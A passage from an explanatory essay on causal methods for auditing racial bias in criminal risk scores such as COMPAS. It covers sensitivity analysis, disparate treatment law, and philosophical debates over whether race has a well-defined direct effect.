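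Sensitivity analysis deals with that problem more directly. In the version that Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues published in 2019, the auditor keeps one graph and varies the strength of the hidden common causes. A linear model shows how this works. Let

W = βD + e,  Y = αD + γW + f

where W is the number of prior arrests, e and f are the unexplained parts of W and Y, and ρ is the correlation between them. If hidden causes make ρ positive, a regression that adjusts for W will not estimate α correctly. The correction is

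true α = estimated α + βρσ_f/σ_e

where σ_e and σ_f are the standard deviations of e and f. Suppose race adds two prior arrests on average, σ_e is 5 and σ_f is 0.5. If ρ is 0.2, the correction is 2 × 0.2 × 0.5/5 = 0.04, so an estimate of zero would hide a direct effect of 4 percentage points. If ρ is 0.1, it would hide 2 points.

Auditors cannot estimate ρ from the data, but people familiar with the county's policing can debate whether 0.2 is plausible. Auditors can also calculate how large ρ would have to be to change the conclusion. If an unmeasured factor such as neighbourhood links race and rearrest, the audit would need a further correction, which could be in the opposite direction.

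### Which paths are unfair?

Measuring the effect along a path does not show whether that effect is unfair. Chiappa and Isaac discuss a college where women apply more often to certain departments. If those departments admit a smaller share of applicants, the college could argue that it is not responsible for women's lower admission rate. Someone concerned with society as a whole could object that social pressure had steered women towards those departments. The path would also be unfair if the college had lowered admission rates in the departments that women prefer.

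Plečko and Bareinboim turn such judgements into a test. The auditor labels each of the three parts as permitted or forbidden. A forbidden part must be zero in the predictions, and a permitted part must be as large in the predictions as in the actual outcomes. Forbidding all three leads to equal rates of high-risk labels for each race, while permitting all three leads to predictive parity, the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS.

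In their example, an imaginary court permits only the spurious part, which comes from age and gender. Northpointe's predictions fail because the direct and indirect parts are 6.00 and 7.73 points instead of zero. The spurious part passes because its 3.75 points are not detectably different from the 3.17 points in actual rearrest (p = 0.30). If the court also permitted the use of criminal records, the estimates would stay the same, but the indirect part's 7.73 points would have to be close enough to the 5.06 points in actual rearrest instead of to zero.

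Researchers also disagree about whether the spurious part of a disparity is unfair. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2024) describes a trial system that relies on age in a county where Muslims happen to be younger than Christians. More innocent Muslims are convicted, but Di Bello and colleagues see no unfairness based on religion because changing a defendant's religion would not change the verdict. Rho and colleagues count the spurious link between race and the COMPAS score as unfair, arguing that an algorithm could infer where people live and use this against Black defendants. Their argument is strongest if the tool uses an unrecorded stand-in for race, and weaker if the link comes from age.

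Di Bello and colleagues propose that a person's race should not change their risk of a wrongful decision. For innocent defendants, this means that the chance of conviction must be the same whichever race an intervention assigns them. They accept that a decision-maker may have to use race explicitly to achieve this, for example to correct for evidence that is less reliable for one group.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

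American law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a trait such as race, from disparate impact, using a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more than another. An employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it is a business necessity. Plečko and Bareinboim link disparate treatment to direct effects and disparate impact to the other parts of the gap.

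A direct effect in a causal graph matches the legal doctrine of disparate treatment only approximately. The direct effect includes every path through variables the auditor did not record, whereas a disparate treatment claim generally requires evidence of intent. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that the 6-point direct effect of race in Northpointe's predictions clearly violates the doctrine. But COMPAS does not ask for a defendant's race, and the effect could run through questionnaire answers that are missing from their data. Disparate impact cases raise causal questions too. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a 2015 Supreme Court housing case as requiring a plaintiff to show a strong causal connection between the practice and the disparity.

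The rule on business necessity comes from employment law, so it does not apply to a defendant challenging a risk score, who would usually rely on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Since *Washington v. Davis* in 1976, the Supreme Court has required proof of a discriminatory purpose in equal protection cases, and a racial disparity is not enough by itself. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act also applies to courts and police forces that receive federal money. For decades, federal agencies had regulations under Title VI that covered disparate impact.

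On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and to begin removing the concept from their regulations. The Justice Department removed it from its Title VI regulations that December. Workers can still sue over disparate impact because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. State laws also remain in force. For risk scores, however, federal enforcement now depends more on proof of disparate treatment. An auditor who finds only that race affects scores through arrest records would have less to offer a federal agency than before, even if the police had made those arrests unfairly.

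## Is a direct effect of race well defined?

An auditor can estimate the direct effect of race on rearrest, or assume that it is zero, only if "direct effect of race" has a definite meaning. Some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that it does. One criticism is that whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables the analyst includes in the graph. A more radical criticism is that race partly consists of the living conditions that the graph shows as a separate node, so nobody could change a defendant's race and leave those conditions as they were.

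### Two graphs of race and wages

The philosopher Lily Hu develops the criticism about drawn variables in Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020). Hu's example is the effect of race on wages in a racially segmented labour market, where Black and white workers tend to hold different kinds of jobs. An analyst could draw this effect in two ways:

Simple: D → wages

Complex: D → position in the labour market → wages,  D → wages

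The choice of graph can greatly change the size of the direct effect. Suppose that white workers earn $30 an hour in the better-paid segment and $20 in the worse-paid one, and that employers in both segments pay Black workers $1 less. If 70% of white workers and 40% of Black workers are in the better-paid segment, white workers earn $27 an hour on average and Black workers earn $23. The whole $4 gap is a direct effect of race in the simple graph, but only $1 of it is direct in the complex graph, where the other $3 is indirect.

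Two analysts who draw these graphs can agree about every cause of low wages, including that segmentation carries part of the effect. The one who draws the simple graph treats segmentation as background, much as people say that a match caused a fire without mentioning oxygen. Hu concludes that the facts about causes do not determine which graph to use. If discrimination is the direct effect of race, these analysts will still disagree about how much discrimination there is.

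A defender could say that "direct effect" refers to a particular mechanism, such as racial animus, and that the analyst should draw everything else as a node. Hu replies that no statistical adjustment can show that the remaining gap is animus. Researchers who send employers identical CVs under the names Greg and Jamal infer racial prejudice from the difference in callbacks. If they found a difference between Katies and Claires, they would not infer prejudice against Claires. They rely on what they already know about race in the United States.

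### Can more context make the arrow disappear?

The direct effect shrinks as an analyst adds mediators to the graph, and Hu points out that it can vanish. In the earlier example of equal offending and unequal arrest, the graph needs an arrow from D to τ because officers respond to perceived race. If the auditor adds a node for the officer's decision, that arrow disappears. The auditor could then truthfully say that race has no direct effect on rearrest, even though police behavior would not have changed.

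Before looking at the data, Han and colleagues assumed that race has no direct effect on outcomes, so this is not a finding. Hu's argument suggests that the assumption may only be a way of sorting effects into direct and indirect, rather than a claim about Broward County.

Adding a node to a graph reroutes an effect without removing it, so the total effect of race on wages is $4 in both graphs. Unless effects cancel exactly, adding a mediator can remove a direct arrow but cannot create one. Leaving out an arrow is therefore a stronger claim in a graph with few nodes than in a detailed one. Han and colleagues use few nodes and leave out the arrows from race to rearrest and from race to context, so in their graph race can affect rearrest only through the score band. Adding a node for the officer's decision would not make this true, because that node would lie on a path from race to rearrest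 that bypasses the band. The graph thus makes a claim about Broward that could be false. The assumption reduces to a choice of nodes only if the auditor lets context absorb effects of race.

Traag and Waltman (2024), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, offer definitions that partly avoid Hu's problem. They define a bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, and a disparity as a direct or indirect causal effect with a bias somewhere along its path. Whether an effect is justified is an ethical question that cannot be answered from data. One of their examples is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which a company required a high-school diploma that its business did not need. Race affected people's chances of having a diploma, so they describe the case as a diploma bias in hiring that produced a racial disparity.

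In the policing example, the short graph shows a racial bias in rearrest. The detailed graph shows a racial bias in officers' decisions, which produces a racial disparity in rearrest. Adding a node changes which variable the auditor calls biased, but not whether there is a racial disparity in rearrest.

These definitions still depend on whether race affects context. A dashed link is not a causal path, so in Han and colleagues' graph a gap that comes from housing is neither a racial bias nor a racial disparity, however unfair the housing market may be. The gap becomes a racial disparity if landlords turn away Black tenants and the auditor draws that as an arrow from D to U. Traag and Waltman treat redlining, the practice of refusing services to people in certain areas, similarly. If people of one race cannot get into some neighbourhoods, an insurer that relies on postcodes produces a racial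 disparity even if that reliance is itself justified.

### The constitutive view of race

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) question whether race and labour-market position are separate, as Hu's wage graphs assume. Their argument rests on modularity, the requirement that each mechanism in a causal graph can change without altering the others. The controlled direct effect of sex on admission to Berkeley, for example, makes sense only if an analyst can change applicants' sex and department separately.

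*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a failure of modularity with a graph that contains both an object's colour and its exact shade. Nobody can turn a crimson object blue while keeping it crimson, so the effect of colour with shade held fixed has no meaning.

Applied to rearrest, the argument has four steps:

1. The direct effect of race on rearrest is what would happen if race changed while context and score stayed fixed.
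2. This makes sense only if race and context can change separately.
3. Race partly consists of social conditions, including some that the graph counts as context.
4. Race and context therefore cannot change separately, and the direct effect is undefined. It is not zero, and it is not anything else.

The third step is the controversial one. Mossé and colleagues distinguish thin and thick versions of the view that race is a social construction. On the thin version, society created racial categories, but a person's race depends only on appearance and ancestry. On the thick version, it also depends on social facts. Taylor, for instance, includes the employment, insurance and housing conditions that go with a certain appearance and ancestry. Han and colleagues' U also consists mainly of employment and housing.

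Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue for the thick version because the thin one makes race too much like having size 8 feet. Kohler-Hausmann had already used this argument against CV experiments in 2019. *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019) explains that if race were a surface trait, an employer who preferred Gregs to Jamals would merely be irrational, like one who preferred applicants with certain initials. Researchers study Greg and Jamal because those names are tied to a history of racial subordination. But when they make the CVs otherwise identical, they remove much of that history's effect on Black applicants' education and work.

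On this view, D and U are not separate things, so a common cause or selection bias could not explain the dashed arrow between them. Their relation would be closer to that between a colour and its shades. Han and colleagues suggest that unequal housing and work may explain the gap in the low band. On the constitutive view, that would be a racial explanation rather than an alternative to one. The assumption that race itself has no direct effect would then concern only features such as skin colour and ancestry, which remain when race is separated from its social conditions.

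Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by elimination. Sceptics deny that races exist, so on their view there is no race to change. Constructivists keep the concept to fight injustice, and Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that race in this sense cannot vary apart from that purpose. That leaves the view of race as a biological trait, which science has discredited. Kasirzadeh and Smart overlook thin constructivism, which rejects racial biology but still lets an analyst separate race from housing.

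They also ask which imagined world counts as the same except for race. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) gives the example of Jamal, who has a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. His white counterpart could have a 3.7 at the same school, a 3.9 there to allow for the school's racial gap in grades, or a 3.82 at the mostly white school nearby to allow for the national gap. Likewise, a low-risk Black defendant's white counterpart could have the same flat and job, or the flat and job typical of white defendants. Intervening on race in Han and colleagues' graph selects the first of these two, because context stays fixed.

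Courts face this choice too. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, an employer fired a gay man. The Supreme Court's majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

Traag and Waltman accept that these questions are hard, but point out that other causes raise them too. Researchers who study whether interdisciplinary papers receive fewer citations also have to decide whether a paper's topic and style would change if it were less interdisciplinary.

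The comparison with colours is also imperfect, because an object cannot be crimson without being red, whereas a Black defendant can have a secure home and a steady job. A thick constructivist can answer that no single condition decides a person's race. That is plausible, but it weakens the argument, because people of the same race can then differ in housing even if race and housing are closely connected across society.

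### Perceived race

Han and colleagues cite Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, as well as Kasirzadeh and Smart, in a footnote. They respond by treating perceived race as the cause and drawing conclusions only about groups. Greiner and Rubin proposed this approach in 2011. The researcher changes what a decision-maker perceives, for instance by putting a different name on the file that a prosecutor reads, rather than imagining a change in anyone's race.

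Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that the problem recurs in the prosecutor's perception. They imagine a society that believes in witches. When its members see a woman with a pointed hat and a warty nose waving a stick, they perceive a witch casting a spell, rather than a witch and, separately, a waving stick. A prosecutor may similarly read the same criminal record differently depending on the arrestee's race. If the prosecutor expects Black people to face a higher lifetime risk of arrest, a clean record is surprising for a Black arrestee and ordinary for a white one. If both were arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the white arrestee is the surprising one. Making the files identical therefore makes the arrestees alike in what the files record but different in how surprising the prosecutor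 finds it.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite psychological studies in which Black-sounding names led people to form beliefs about income and criminal record, and in which people were more likely to see a push as violent if the person pushing was Black. They conclude that a researcher has to decide which of these beliefs a prosecutor may fairly act on before deciding what to hold equal. For example, Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees with similar cases at similar rates, and concluded that perceived race had little effect. But someone who thinks prosecutors should give less weight to arrests that resulted from heavier policing could consider those similar rates unfair.

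Perceived race may have effects even if this criticism is right. A researcher who changes the name on a file can measure the effect of everything the name brings to mind, and the dispute is over what to call that effect. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people do not agree on what a perception of race is. But as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann observe, a researcher can study how members of a society perceive witches without sharing that society's theory of witches.

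Rearrest raises a different problem, because no single person decides when it happens. The time to rearrest depends on patrol officers, probation officers, landlords, employers and neighbours who call the police, all of whom form their own impressions of the defendant's race over months or years. The sheriff's record of race captures only one such impression. Setting perceived race for the whole period would mean changing all these impressions, and the landlords' and employers' reactions would then change the defendant's housing and work, which the graph holds fixed. Perceived race is therefore a good way to define the effect of race on one decision, such as whether an officer makes a stop, but it gives the missing arrow from D to τ a less clear meaning.

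### Bundles and signals

In 2016 Sen and Wasow proposed treating race as a "bundle of sticks", a set of elements such as name, skin colour and neighbourhood, and studying one element at a time. Racial discrimination occurs if any element leads to worse treatment. Researchers can vary many of these elements in practice, without asking what it would mean to change the whole bundle.

Mossé and colleagues report Kohler-Hausmann's objection that changing one component of race can change the others. For example, if researchers flooded a city with CVs from people called Jamal, employers might come to see the name differently. Mossé and colleagues think this matters little in small experiments but could matter for a sweeping policy.

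This reply to the constitutive view is the most useful one for studying rearrest, because it doesn't need a single decision-maker. The Maryland housing pilot varied where Black men lived after prison and then counted rearrests. A larger version could measure the effect of housing whether or not housing is part of race. Testing whether officers respond to skin colour would need a separate study. Results from a few dozen participants might not apply to a county that rehoused everyone leaving jail, because landlords and police could change their behaviour.

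Weinberger suggested in 2022 that names and similar cues are signals of race, not parts of it, so an experimenter can change them without changing race. Mossé and colleagues reply that a thick constructivist would have to reclassify every supposed part of race, including schooling and social position, as a signal, which amounts to adopting the thin view. They also doubt that a name is an isolated signal, because it can change how an employer reads the rest of the CV.

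Comparing traffic stops before and after dark fits Weinberger's approach, since darkness hides signals of race from officers. The comparison gives an auditor evidence about one of the many decisions that can lead to rearrest.

### Race as an abstraction

Mossé and colleagues propose putting race and its parts in different graphs. They imagine a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. In one graph, the exact shade of an object affects pecking, and in a simpler one, its colour does. A translation rule, which they call an alignment, maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The simpler graph is a sound abstraction if changing the shade and then translating always gives the same result as translating first and then changing the colour. This holds if the bird ignores differences between shades of the same colour.

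For race, the detailed graph contains appearance, ancestry, name, education, work and so on, and the simpler graph contains race. Changing someone's race means changing enough of these details that the translation rule gives a different race. Modularity has to hold within each graph, but not between them. The details that make up race must not include the outcome, which is possible if the outcome has not happened yet when the study begins.

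The approach has a problem when different details have different effects. Replacing Greg with Jamal on a CV may not change an employer's response by the same amount as replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. A researcher would have to average these effects, and Mossé and colleagues accept that how to weight them depends partly on which differences one thinks matter for discrimination.

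If housing and work are parts of race, an auditor who adopts this approach cannot keep D and U in the same graph. The auditor would need a simple graph containing race and rearrest, and a detailed one containing appearance, ancestry, housing, work and rearrest. Han and colleagues' assumption has a clear meaning in the detailed graph, which is that no arrow runs from appearance or ancestry to rearrest. But if that is true and housing does affect rearrest, race is a poor abstraction, because its effect in the simple graph has no single value. Changing a Black defendant's appearance and ancestry would not affect rearrest, but changing their housing as well would, and both could count as changing the defendant's race.

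### Must everything else be equal?

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, rejects the assumption, shared by many defenders and critics of causal methods, that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. Leavitt accepts that a racial category may include the conditions that usually go with it, but argues that membership in the category depends on actual or presumed descent. A researcher can therefore pair any race with any set of conditions, including unusual pairings such as a white arrestee from Brownsville.

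Suppose a decision-maker responds to people who differ in race and in other features x. Write Y(d, x) for the average response to someone of race d with features x. Leavitt defines a family of effects, with these two at the extremes:

All-else-equal effect = Σₓ [Y(1, x) − Y(0, x)] × Pr(x)

Within-race effect = Σₓ Y(1, x) × Pr(x | D = 1) − Σₓ Y(0, x) × Pr(x | D = 0)

The all-else-equal effect is calculated using the same mix of features for both races, while the within-race effect uses each race's own mix. A researcher can estimate both from one experiment if people are randomly assigned to decision-makers and every relevant combination of race and features occurs.

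To show the difference, Leavitt reanalysed an experiment by Zárate and colleagues in which Hispanic adults rated a politician after hearing a campaign speech. The politician was either Josh Martin, described as white, or Josué Martínez, described as Latino. Some speeches included two sentences of Spanish, in either an American or a native accent. The same actor recorded every version. Leavitt based the mix of accents on candidates for the US House of Representatives who had advertised in Spanish.

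| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of white politician (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average rating of Latino politician (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Share of white House candidates | 96% | 4% |
| Share of Hispanic House candidates | 17% | 83% |
| Share of both groups together | 48% | 52% |

Within each accent, the politician's race made almost no difference. The all-else-equal effect is −0.01 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.03). For the within-race effect, the average rating is 0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62 ≈ 0.60 for the Latino politician and 0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63 ≈ 0.50 for the white one, a difference of 0.10 (interval 0.04 to 0.15). Hispanic voters therefore prefer a Hispanic candidate by the within-race measure but not by the all-else-equal measure.

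Almost all of the 0.10 comes from accent. A critic could call this an effect of speaking Spanish well, and the experiment cannot rule that out. Leavitt answers that it is an effect of race if accent is part of what being Hispanic means, and that the researcher has to defend that view openly.

Leavitt also estimated the effect of perceived race by dividing the effect of the name and label on ratings by their effect on perceived race. Seeing the politician as Hispanic raised the rating by 0.14 when the whole speech was in English, but had no detectable effect with either Spanish accent. Accent also changed perceived race. When the white politician spoke Spanish with a native accent, 35% of respondents took him to be Hispanic, compared with 8% when he spoke only English. This supports Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's claim that people perceive race partly through other features.

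In the invented county where heavily policed neighbourhoods produced the whole 6-point gap in rearrest, the all-else-equal effect of race is zero and the within-race effect is 6 percentage points. The missing arrow in Han and colleagues' graph means only that the all-else-equal effect is zero. An auditor could accept that and still think that being Black, with the living conditions that usually accompany it in that county, leads to earlier rearrest.

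Leavitt's method cannot yet estimate these effects in Broward because it relies on random assignment, and Leavitt leaves observational data to later work. Officers in different parts of a county deal with different defendants, so the 5.3-point gap in the low band may partly reflect differences between officers.

Some members of Leavitt's family lie between the two extremes. For example, health researchers compare the care of Black and white patients who have the same medical needs, but let income differ as it actually does between the groups, because need justifies a difference in care and income does not. An auditor of rearrest might similarly hold offending equal and let housing differ, but the Broward data include neither variable.
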